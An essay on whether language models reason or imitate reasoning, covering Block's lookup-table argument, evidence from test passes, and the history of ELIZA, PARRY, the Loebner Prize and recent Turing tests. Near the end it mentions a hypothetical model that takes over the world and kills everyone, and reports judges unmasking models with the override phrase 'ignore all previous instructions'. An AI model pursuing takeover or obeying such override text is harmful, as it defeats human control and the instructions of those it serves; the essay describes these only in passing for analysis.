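If people can't write the table and it doesn't appear by chance, a program has to produce it. McDermott supposes that cognitive scientists might one day write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and is as intelligent as she is. Programmers sometimes speed up a program by *unrolling* a loop, which means replacing an instruction to repeat a step three times, for example, with the step written out three times. Because the conversation is limited to an hour, the Aunt Bertha program can do only a finite number of things, so a mechanical process of this kind could turn it into a huge list of instructions of the form "if the judge has said this,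 reply with that", which is Block's table. The replies would be the same at every stage. McDermott asks at which stage the program would stop being intelligent, and since he can find none, he concludes that Block can't simply assume that the table is unintelligent.

McDermott's question has the same weakness as the argument that a man isn't bald because nobody can name the hair whose loss made him bald.

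The same process could turn a program that multiplies one-digit numbers into a printed multiplication table, and all the multiplication would be done by the time the table was complete.

McDermott's argument about where sensible replies come from is stronger. Whether actors or a program made Block's table, somebody or something had to work out what to say. So the machine's sensible replies did depend on reasoning, which took place earlier and somewhere else. People suspect the same of language models, which learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote while reasoning, and which might only be repeating it.

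### Whether a compressed system inherits Block's conclusion

A language model is much too small to play back text in quite the way Block's machine does. A hypothetical model with a trillion 16-bit weights, for example, has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Shieber's method, a table of that size would cover everything a judge might say for less than three seconds. If the model can hold a long conversation on any subject, it must produce most of its replies in some way that takes less storage.

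Block also considered a program that memorises less. He pointed out that people taking a long Turing test would misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a program that only had to match most people might need just a small number of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. This hybrid is closer than the full memorising machine to what people suspect current models are doing, and physics doesn't obviously rule it out.

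McDermott replies that nobody has produced a short list of tricks that would make much difference to a number like 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. He suspects that many people have seen a simple chatbot, know how little it contains, and vaguely imagine that a program ten times longer would survive ten times as long. He also warns that "one man's tricks are another man's trade", since any program is a bag of tricks if "tricks" means programming techniques in general.

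One of his examples shows how a trick can save space. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the program for his name. A pure table needs separate sets of entries for Pradeep, Fred and Michio. A programmer can merge them all by having the program store whatever name the judge typed and type it back when he asks. The program is now far smaller, and it obviously isn't reasoning about names.

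We can try to save space in the same way on Ann's trophies. A pure table needs a separate entry for each number of trophies combined with each thing Ann might do to them. To merge those entries, the program has to store the current number, raise it when Ann adds a trophy and lower it when she takes one away. But a program that does this is working out the sum, and the stored number is an intermediate step that supports the answer.

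So Block's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a system that compresses and generalises, and Block didn't think it would. He considered his machine unintelligent because a programmer had already thought of every reply it gave. He wrote that if engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it.

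Compression doesn't guarantee reasoning either. Block mentions a version of ELIZA that took up just two hundred lines of code, and it didn't reason at all. Its rules were compact because they were shallow, and anyone who tested its limits soon found them. Memorisation is an implausible explanation for good answers only when the system is compact and the questions are both wide-ranging and unfamiliar. Shieber's calculation covers everything a judge could say, but real judges mostly say fairly ordinary things, and a system might remember a great many of those, at least roughly.

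### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a working hypothesis that current reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He places this between pattern-matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern-matching. When the magazine asked him about an OpenAI model's solution of a well-known open problem in mathematics, he said that "we are in wondrous times". But he thinks researchers have been too quick to accept a convenient explanation of the models' results.

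He hypothesizes that a model's chain of thought is like the words you might mumble to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they help you recall something useful. On this account, the intermediate text adds material to the model's input that makes a good continuation more likely, and the model assembles an answer from pieces that resemble reasoning it has seen.

The hypothesis would explain why, in experiments including some from Kambhampati's own laboratory, models did just as well after researchers replaced their written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones. It would also explain why models have improved so steadily in mathematics and programming. In those fields a computer can check whether an answer is right, so developers can reward a model for every success and build up a huge stock of worked examples. Kambhampati expects each model to have an "inference horizon",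 a limit to how far it can follow a series of steps. He thinks newer models can follow longer series mostly because they have absorbed more examples, usually without learning the general method.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine that earlier results from Apple, which seemed to reveal such a limit, came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. In his view, OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and anyone can see this by reading its chain of thought. However, OpenAI released only a summary, which two people had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' raw chains of thought private, so it is difficult for outsiders to settle the matter.

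Part of the disagreement may come from the word "retrieval", which covers two different processes. A model might retrieve a whole answer, as Block's machine does. Or it might retrieve one step, use the result to choose the next, and continue until it has an answer. A child who solves the problem about Ann's trophies remembers that two and one make three, and then that three take away two leaves one. She has memorised both facts, but she reasons when she puts them together. Mathematicians also recall theorems that other people proved and reason from them. If models retrieve steps in this way, and each step depends on the last, then approximate retrieval is a way of reasoning, at least on the procedural definition. It is an alternative to reasoning only if the model combines the steps because similar steps appeared together in its training data.

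### What a pass is worth when imitation improves

All of these possibilities affect the chance that a system would pass a test without reasoning. Take the same illustrative starting point as before, a probability of 0.2 that the system can reason and a reasoner that passes nine times in ten. If non-reasoners pass only 5 percent of the time, the probability that a system which passes can reason is

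(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82.

If imitation improves until non-reasoners pass 60 percent of the time, it is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27.

The same pass that once made reasoning very likely now raises its probability only from 20 to 27 percent.

This is why it matters what a system's developers were aiming at. If the rat-tracking AI in *The flawed Turing test*, a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, passed a Turing test, we would be impressed because nobody had designed it to pass. When developers design a system to pass a particular test, they can greatly increase a non-reasoner's chance of passing, but they can't increase a reasoner's chance much because it would probably have passed anyway. If their efforts raise the non-reasoner's chance from 5 to 60 percent and the reasoner's from 90 to 99 percent, a pass multiplies the odds that the system reasons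 by only 1.65 instead of 18.

Better imitation can make a pass very weak evidence of reasoning, but a pass counts against reasoning only if imitators pass more often than reasoners do. That is unlikely on an arithmetic problem about trophies, but more likely in the Turing test, where the judge is looking for a human. Block noted that judges might reject a truly intelligent machine because of its machine-like style. If a reasoning machine with that style passed 30 percent of the time, and a more humanlike imitator passed 60 percent of the time, a pass would lower the probability of reasoning from 20 percent to 11 percent.

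Weak evidence can also add up. Passing a test that non-reasoners pass 60 percent of the time multiplies the odds of reasoning by only 1.5, but passing ten such tests would multiply them by about 58 and raise the probability from 20 percent to over 93 percent. This works only if the tests are independent, so that a trick that works on one doesn't help with the others. The same trick could work on ten sums about trophies, so passing all ten should count more like one pass than ten.

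### What would count against it

Anyone who thinks a system is only imitating reasoning can explain each new pass by saying the imitation has improved. They risk holding a view that no result could prove wrong. Shieber recounts an example from the 1970s. James Moor had argued that passing the Turing test would be good inductive evidence that a machine thinks. Stalker replied that a better explanation was that the machine was following a computational procedure. But every computer follows a computational procedure, whatever test it passes or fails, so this explanation could never turn out to be wrong. It also doesn't clearly rule out thinking, since thinking might itself be such a procedure.

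Block's machine doesn't show that chatbots only imitate reasoning. It is logically possible that a chatbot is looking up its replies in a table, but it is equally possible that your neighbour is. When Block considered the objection that people might turn out to work like his machine, he appealed to common sense and to experiments in cognitive psychology as evidence of how people actually work. A claim that a language model is only imitating needs the same sort of evidence about the model.

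The claim is testable only if it explains how the imitation works in enough detail to predict which questions a system will fail. People who hold it should also say in advance roughly how often a system that worked that way would pass. Kambhampati's inference horizon is a start, because it implies that models will fail when a problem takes too many steps. But if the horizon is just wherever a model fails, the hypothesis will fit any result. He would need to say how many steps a given model should manage, and how closely a problem must resemble the training data for the model to retrieve a solution.

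Suppose a critic believes that a model answers questions about Ann by finding similar stories in its training data. He could predict that it will fail if Ann has invented objects instead of trophies and adds or removes some of them two hundred times in an irregular order. If the model repeatedly gets such stories right, his account is wrong. He can propose a more sophisticated imitator, but he then has to say what that one can't do. If the new imitator keeps count of the objects through all two hundred changes and uses the count to answer, there seems to be little reason to still call it an imitator.

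## Two other answers: judge the process, or judge only what the system can do

We stop calling a system an imitator if it gets its answers by keeping an accurate count of Ann's objects. Some people think that whether a system reasons depends entirely on how it gets its answers, and that a test score alone shouldn't even lead us to presume that it reasons. Others think the method hardly matters if the answers are good, and would happily stop using the word "reasoning".

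### The Martians

Block used *psychologism* to mean the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could give the same replies to anything anyone could say to them, and yet only one might be intelligent. His example of the unintelligent system was the memorising machine.

Psychologism rules out some ways of producing behaviour but doesn't require any particular one, so a language model could reason in a way that no human does. To show that psychologism isn't prejudiced in favour of creatures that think as we do, Block imagined Martians who behave just like us. They trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but psychologists from both planets find that the two species' minds work very differently. The minds might differ like two machines that draw inferences from English, one working directly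 on English sentences and the other first translating them into an artificial language with simpler rules. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude for that reason that the Martians aren't intelligent.

Block couldn't say exactly which ways of producing answers his view rules out. He thought his machine lacked a certain "richness", which perhaps had something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He pointed out that you can refute a definition of life by showing that it would make paper clips alive, even without a better definition. But this doesn't help much in judging a language model, which is a far less obvious case than a paper clip. Block also suspected that a computer wouldn't be intelligent if it worked out your replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. Such a computer would hardly be simple, so something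 else would have to be wrong with it, and he admitted that his argument here was incomplete.

Psychologism is a claim about what intelligence is, not about what counts as evidence for it. Whether a piece of metal is gold depends on its atoms, but a jeweller can still get good evidence from how it reacts to a drop of acid. Block agreed that we normally judge whether a system is intelligent by what it can do, and insisted only that this can mislead us. So you can accept psychologism and still presume that a system which passes a good test can reason. To reject that presumption, you also have to think that systems could easily pass without reasoning.

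### Names that assume the answer

Decades before he wrote about Block's table, McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned researchers against naming programs after the abilities they hoped the programs had. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent". McDermott advised the researcher to call it "G0034" instead and see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 did some part of understanding.

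The terms "reasoning model" and "chain of thought" are open to the same complaint. If you read that G0034 produced four lines of text and then the word "one", you may wonder whether the four lines had anything to do with the answer. You may not think to ask if you read instead that a reasoning model thought about Ann's trophies and answered "one". Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), extends the warning to the names of tests. After machines beat the human scores on benchmarks with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", headline writers described the machines as better than people at understanding language.

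McDermott's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a program has an ability. This is fair, since a name is not evidence. But right answers are some evidence, so anyone who can point to them has begun to meet that burden. The rule should also apply to sceptics. The names "approximate retrieval" and "stochastic parrot" also assume an answer, so people who use them should give evidence that the model is retrieving or parroting.

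Luciano Floridi and colleagues try to make an argument of this kind in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They argue that language models only appear to perform *abduction*, which means inferring an explanation, as when you see a wet lawn and conclude that it rained. Their reason is that the models produce likely continuations of text and don't check their explanations against reality. But this comes close to the redescription fallacy, because Floridi and colleagues don't say how a model arrives at a particular explanation. The most likely next word after the story about Ann is "one", and adding and subtracting is a good way to find that out.

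### The right answer for the right reason

Mitchell has a practical reason to care about process. She told Quanta Magazine that people need "the right answer for the right reason" if they are going to trust these systems. If a system was right for a reason that also applies to the next case, it will probably be right again.

In a lecture she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she describes an experiment in which her group gave puzzles to people and three reasoning models. In each puzzle, pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule based on a concept such as "inside" and "outside", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the models. A solver who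 relies on some other rule that happens to fit may get the next grid wrong, so the models' scores on the grids probably made them look more dependable than they were. The percentages are only a rough guide, however, because a stated rule isn't always the one the solver used.

Nwadike and colleagues argue more generally that accuracy can't distinguish memory, association and search. One benchmark question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which requires only remembering the term "appeal to ignorance". The question about Sammy and the populated areas requires only association. A third question describes a study in which a special programme for young children improved their chances at school. The study's report concludes that a similar programme would help all children. The solver has to pick the statement that best exposes the gap in this argument, which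 is that many of the children had already received some other education without the researchers knowing. Nwadike and colleagues think this requires a search through possible interpretations. But each question earns one mark, so you can't tell from a score of two out of three whether the system can search. You might not be able to tell even from a perfect score if the system has practised on thousands of similar questions.

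### Why a single pass limits the search

They also argue that a language model can't search for as long as a problem requires unless it writes something down. This is because a model with a hundred layers works like an office with a hundred rows of clerks. All the clerks in a row work at the same time, then hand their results to the row behind, and no one ever passes anything to an earlier row.

This office can solve some long problems easily. If Ann adds or removes trophies two hundred times, one row of clerks can separate the additions from the removals, and later rows can total each group and subtract, without following the story in order. But in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, counters appear and disappear on a grid according to fixed rules about the neighbouring squares. To find the position after ten thousand turns, you generally have to work through the turns, because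 nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A row of clerks might manage a few turns at once, but a hundred rows will run out long before the ten-thousandth turn. The office also can't spend longer on a harder problem, since every problem goes through the same hundred rows.

The clerks can get round this by writing the latest position on a card and sending it back to the first row. A language model can do the same with a chain of thought. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealised model allowed to write *t* tokens can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, can finish in *t* steps. Developers could instead build networks that loop internally, but these are slower to train on hardware designed to do many operations at once, so developers usually cap the number of loops.

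For these reasons, Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a system's intermediate steps are faithful and valid. Steps are faithful if the answer depends on them, which an evaluator can test by changing one that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. Valid steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with each other. A child who writes that two and one make four, and then uses the four, has written a faithful step but not a valid one. Evaluators can also check steps that aren't in English, by running steps written as a program or replaying a log of the tools a model used.

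The fixed-depth argument concerns problems of unlimited length, but every question on an actual test has a limited length. A network with a hundred layers may take several dependent steps in a single pass, so a model that immediately outputs "one" may still have gone from two to three to one in that pass. The argument also shows only what written steps make possible, so experiments are needed to find out whether a model uses them.

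But suppose a model correctly works out a problem as long as ten thousand turns of the Game of Life, without a shortcut or another program's help. Its intermediate results must have passed through the text it wrote, because in a standard language model nothing else carries a result from the last layer back to the first. Those results might still be in a form that no human reader would recognise.

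### Whether anyone can inspect the process

It is hard to judge a system by its process when outsiders can't see that process. Nwadike and colleagues prefer written steps to internal ones partly because companies don't share their best models' weights and internal activity. But the leading companies now keep the raw chains of thought private too, so outsiders often can't examine either.

It would also be a strange standard to apply to people, since we believe a pupil can add without scanning her brain. Nwadike and colleagues themselves cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life could communicate only through a speech-generating device. Without it, nobody could have followed his reasoning, but he would have reasoned just as well. So if we can't see a system's steps, we should say we don't know how it got its answer, not that it didn't reason.

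Psychologists, however, can investigate how people and animals get their answers without looking inside them. Clever Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face, which showed that he had been relying on cues from the questioner. Mitchell's lecture gives a more recent example. In 2007, researchers reported that infants who had watched a puppet show preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down, and concluded that infants prefer helpful behaviour. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they moved the bounce to the scenes with the unhelpful puppet, the infants seemed to prefer that puppet instead. The first study's lead author disputed this explanation, but in 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference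 for the helper.

The same method works on a closed model. If two accounts of how the model gets its answers predict different results on a new question, anyone who can use the model can test them by asking it that question. The demand to look at process is therefore much less strange, but it is also a demand for better behavioural tests.

### Judging only what it can do

People who would rather drop the word "reasoning" can cite Turing, who wanted to replace the question of whether a machine can think with the question of whether it could pass his test. OpenAI's Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do". He wants models to solve problems that matter and speed up science, and arguments about whether they succeed in the proper way don't help with that. (He also thinks they reason as humans do, so he hasn't dropped the word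 himself.)

Alexander made the point with a story about a future model that takes over the world and kills everyone. Thousands of years later, alien archaeologists discover that its training data described Alexander the Great and Caesar. They conclude that the model was only matching patterns in what those two did and never showed true intelligence. Alexander's response was, in effect, that the distinction wouldn't matter.

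This attitude makes most sense when we can check each result. How a model found a proof doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. Mitchell similarly grants that scientists can use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and verify its results. It seems to work, even though it relies on complicated statistical associations that nobody fully understands.

But we often have to rely on an answer before we can check it. Suppose a model has completed a thousand tax returns without a mistake. If it got 0.3 percent of such returns wrong, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of a record that good, so its error rate is probably lower than that. But this estimate applies only to returns like those thousand. If yours involves a kind of income that none of them included, you can infer very little from the record alone. You need to know whether the model applies the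 tax rules or adapts the most similar return it has seen, because both methods could have produced the same record but may give different answers for your return.

With people we can often skip this step. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that a person's skill at one task can often predict their skill at similar tasks, while AI systems do very well on some problems and surprisingly fail on similar ones. An accountant who has done a thousand tax returns correctly almost certainly knows how to look up an unfamiliar rule. We can't assume the same of a model until we know more about how it works or have tested it on unfamiliar rules.

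Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that a system should be able to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not you call that reasoning. Nobody could verify this from results alone. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ways to choose two twenty-digit numbers to multiply, and no test will cover more than a tiny fraction of them. We trust a calculator with the untested pairs because we know its method doesn't depend on which digits we type.

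Alexander's archaeologists have the advantage of hindsight, but people who wanted to stop the model would have had to predict what it would do next. A tactic with no ancient counterpart might have beaten a model that could only copy Caesar, but it wouldn't have worked against one that could plan for new situations. They would have had good reason to care which kind of model they faced, even if they never used the word "reasoning".

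Mitchell thinks process matters, but she also bases her standard on what a system does. According to Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, she considers reliably "doing the right thing in a new situation" to be the core of understanding. Someone who cares only about results could accept that standard and would then want the same experiments as Mitchell. That person and Mitchell might still disagree about what to call a system that passed them all.

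## How early chatbots were credited with thought

When a system is tested in conversation, a person usually judges its replies. Since the 1960s, people have often credited chatbots with understanding they didn't have. Many doubts about language models stem from this history, so it matters how those chatbots worked and how hard people tried to expose their limits.

### How ELIZA answered

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines and never set out to invent the chatbot. The program takes its replies from a script, which lists keywords and gives rules for answering sentences that contain them. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a script that imitates a psychotherapist who mostly turns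 a patient's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes she has a reason for asking.

If you type "I know everybody laughed at me", the program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its list of keywords (the longest list Weizenbaum had tried held about fifty). It also changes "I" and "me" to "you" as it reads. It finds two keywords, "I" and "everybody". If it used "I", it might put a stock phrase in front of your words and print "You say you know everybody laughed at you". But keywords can be ranked, and Weizenbaum suggested ranking "everybody" above "I", because people who say "everybody" usually have a particular person in mind. The program then ignores the rest of the sentence and prints a stored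 question, "Who in particular are you thinking of".

A good therapist might well ask that question. But Weizenbaum, not the program, noticed something about how people talk and turned it into a rule. The program applies that rule the same way if you say that everybody likes ice cream.

When a sentence contains no keyword, the program can print a remark that fits almost anything, such as "Please go on" or "I see". It can also return to something the user said earlier. When "my" is the most important keyword in a sentence, the program stores a reworded copy, which it can print later in reply to a sentence with no keyword. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman says early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types the single word "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had found no keyword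 and printed a saved sentence, but the reply makes it seem to have worked out that the boyfriend is a bully.

Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that every other reply in the conversation responded only to what the woman had just typed, and that any further continuity was "entirely illusionary". The conversation may also make the program look better than it was. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reports that the MIT archives contain other versions of the conversation, along with hand-edited records indicating that someone tidied it up for publication.

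ELIZA could not have answered the question about Ann's trophies. Under the rules Weizenbaum published, it gives a sentence that begins "How many trophies" the same replies as one that begins with "what", such as "Why do you ask", regardless of the number of trophies.

### What Weizenbaum claimed and what others claimed

Weizenbaum claimed very little for ELIZA. He explained its rules so that readers would think "I could have written that" and stop being dazzled. He wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether you can "draw valid conclusions" from what someone tells you, and that keeping a conversation going doesn't show that you can. ELIZA would fail this test, because a program has to store at least some of its input to draw conclusions from it, and ELIZA kept almost none.

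Weizenbaum reported that some ELIZA users had been "very hard to convince" that it wasn't human. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew what it was, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which the Eliza Archaeology project quotes, he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding into a program's words is now called the *ELIZA effect*.

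The story of Weizenbaum's secretary asking him to leave the room while she talked to ELIZA is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. She may have wanted privacy, as people do when they write in a diary, without thinking that the program understood her. New users were also told to imagine that they were talking to a psychiatrist about a problem, and never to step out of that role, so they may have played along without believing the fiction. The users who insisted that ELIZA was human are better evidence of misjudgment, but Weizenbaum didn't report how many there were or how long they had talked to it.

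Other people claimed more for ELIZA than Weizenbaum did. Some believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who had collaborated with Weizenbaum for a while, developed his own therapy program at Stanford. Colby argued that an artificial therapist would be better than the monthly visit patients in state hospitals might get, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*. EMHIC Global quotes three psychiatrists who wrote in 1966 that a computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour". The psychiatrists' claims were about helping patients, which a program could do without understanding anything, just as a diary can.

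Weizenbaum's own conclusion in 1976 was mainly moral. He granted that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in psychiatry or in court, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*). He therefore thought we ought not to give them such tasks, and a machine that passed a test of reasoning would not have changed his mind.

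### PARRY and the psychiatrists

In the early 1970s Colby's group wrote PARRY, a program that simulated a patient with paranoia. Unlike ELIZA, which kept no record of how a conversation was going, PARRY kept three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust. It searched each sentence for patterns classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral (Colby and Hilf, 1972, *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients …*). A threat raised the fear level, an insult raised the anger level, and mistrust rose with either. Friendly and neutral remarks lowered all three. PARRY then picked a ready-made sentence to suit the current levels. If an interviewer said "You belong in a hospital" when the anger level was already high, PARRY might answer "Do you know what you are doing?"

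Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and PARRY by teletype. Colby and Hilf sent the paired transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked them which of the two patients was the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Colby and Hilf then asked 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both groups did about as well as chance. But with only 41 replies, the true success rate among psychiatrists could have been anywhere from about 36 to 66 percent, so they may have had some ability to spot the program.

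The computer scientists in this trial were right 48 percent of the time, a score that History of Information wrongly attributes to the psychiatrists. It also reports that 33 psychiatrists worked from transcripts in this trial, but those 33 belonged to a separate study, in which they rated how paranoid each patient seemed and didn't know that a computer was involved.

The design of the tests favored PARRY. To avoid irrelevant questions, Colby and Hilf didn't tell the eight interviewers that one of the patients was a program, but those questions were the most likely to expose it. An assistant also corrected the interviewers' spelling before PARRY received their messages, according to *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter on the tests.

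The choice of patient probably helped even more. One psychiatrist asked PARRY whether it had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and it answered that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this didn't follow, but suggested that the patient had perhaps become so defensive about the underworld that he had decided not to answer directly. If a patient with a broken leg had given that answer, the psychiatrist might have wondered whether the patient had understood the question.

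Weizenbaum responded with a parody. He announced a model of a patient who never answers, and pointed out that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) uses the name "PARRY's finesse" for the general trick of choosing a character whose normal behaviour looks like a program's mistakes. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if its interviewers were experts in both psychiatry and computing.

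### Programs that did draw conclusions

A few programs of the time could pass Weizenbaum's test of understanding on a small scale. He was dissatisfied with a program that hid its misunderstandings, so he wrote a second ELIZA that revealed them. In a conversation he published, a user enters formulas for the areas of circles, spheres and squares, and adds that an object's diameter is twice its radius. The user then says that a ball has a radius of 10 and asks for its area. The program has no definition of a ball, so it prompts the user to say whether to treat the ball as a circle and, when the user says no, as a sphere. It then doubles the radius, squares the result, multiplies by pi and prints about 1,257. When the user asks for the diameter, it prints 20 without further questions.

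SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, went much further. It moved pictures of coloured blocks on a screen in response to commands in English, as American Heritage describes. To put a red block on a green one, it had to check whether anything was standing on either block, find space for whatever was in the way, move it, and then pick up the red block. Each step depended on where the last one had left the blocks. If a user asked why it had moved something, it could look back through its goals and answer that it had needed to clear the block underneath. When a user mentioned a "steeple", SHRDLU replied that it didn't know the word. After the user explained that a steeple is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU could build one.

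This is reasoning by the procedural definition, but SHRDLU could reason only about the blocks on its imaginary table. It had no information about people, prizes or giving things away, so you could have asked it about Ann's trophies only by turning the whole story into one about blocks.

Someone who talked about her mother with both ELIZA and SHRDLU would surely have thought ELIZA the more intelligent. An open conversation can therefore produce a false negative as well as a false positive, because a program that knows about only one subject may make real inferences that the conversation doesn't reveal. As with Deep Blue and chess, SHRDLU's successes were good evidence that it could handle a new arrangement of blocks, but no evidence that it could reason about anything else.

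### The Loebner Prize

In November 1991 Boston's Computer Museum hosted the first contest for the Loebner Prize, which its organisers billed as the first real Turing test. Shieber was one of the referees. The ten judges, members of the public with no special knowledge of computers, each talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. The prize committee knew that no program could pass an unrestricted test, so it limited each conversation to one topic and told the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Dennett, who had insisted on unrestricted questioning a few years earlier, headed the committee.

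Five of the ten judges took the winning program for a human. Across all six programs, the judges made this mistake in eight of 60 cases. The winner's author, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so replies that would have looked like faults in a conversation about wine could pass for whimsy. PARRY had relied on the same kind of finesse. When one judge said that he couldn't say he understood the question, Weintraub's program asked how he knew that he couldn't say he understood the question, and then repeated the rest of his sentence back to him.

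At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would have typed gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it word for word. Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this. Weintraub then suggested repeating a question several times, which the rules also forbade.

Shieber argued that these rules had removed what made Turing's test demanding, and that the prize was bound to reward tricks. He imagined a committee in 1492 offering an annual prize for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner has springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next contest, everyone builds bigger springs instead of taking the time to invent the wing. Like Alexander's ELIZA 2.0, chatbots built to win such a prize could do better every year without getting closer to reasoning.

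The organisers later dropped the limit on topics, but programs still benefited from a well-chosen character. The 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island, according to *Human-Computer Conversation*.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. After five-minute conversations at the Royal Society in London, ten of the thirty judges believed it was human. The chatbot claimed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy who spoke English as a second language, so judges could attribute its ignorance to age and its strange sentences to limited English.

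The organisers counted anything above 30 percent as a pass. Turing had predicted that by about the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling which was the human after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing was forecasting how well machines would do by then, not setting the standard for passing. The ordinary standard is that judges can't reliably tell which is the human, and two-thirds of these judges could.

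The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has. It said between two and four, and suggested three.

*The Limits of Computation* quotes a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum proposed a measure of success for programs that only seem intelligent. The measure is the percentage of observers who are fooled multiplied by how long they take to catch on. The chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges for five minutes, though one question about camels might have exposed it much sooner.

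### Turing tests with language models

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have since run better experiments. Their *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports a public online test in which judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7 percent of games at best, ELIZA in 22 percent and actual humans in 66 percent. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they gave each judge five minutes with a single partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time, ELIZA 22 percent and actual humans 67 percent.

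In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave each judge two partners instead of one, a person and a program, so that the judge could compare them. The judge exchanged messages with both side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants and analysed 1,023 games. They told every language model to convince the judge that it was human, and in some games they also gave it a persona.

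| System | Persona | Games in which the judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

The persona was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture. The model's instructions were to keep most replies under five words, never end a sentence with a full stop, and not pretend to know much about the world. This is a mild form of PARRY's strategy, since few people expect long or careful answers from a bored teenager.

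The persona doubled GPT-4.5's share of wins, although the model's weights were the same in both conditions. The instructions changed how it wrote, and there is no reason to think they made it better at working things out. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can solve the problem about Ann's trophies and ELIZA could not. Suppose GPT-4o can reason. Then a win in this test by a system without a persona would multiply the odds that the system can reason by about 21/23, or 0.9, which makes the win practically worthless as evidence.

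The judges' questions help to explain this. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They most often cited style, such as a typing error, as the reason for their verdicts. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. The judges who did best said something bizarre to see what would happen, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions".

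Ignorance also turned out to be a good clue that a witness was human. At the first Loebner contest, in 1991, three judges had mistaken a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer, one of them reasoning that no human would know so much. Programs then contained very little information, so this was a poor reason, but it would have been a sensible one in 2025.

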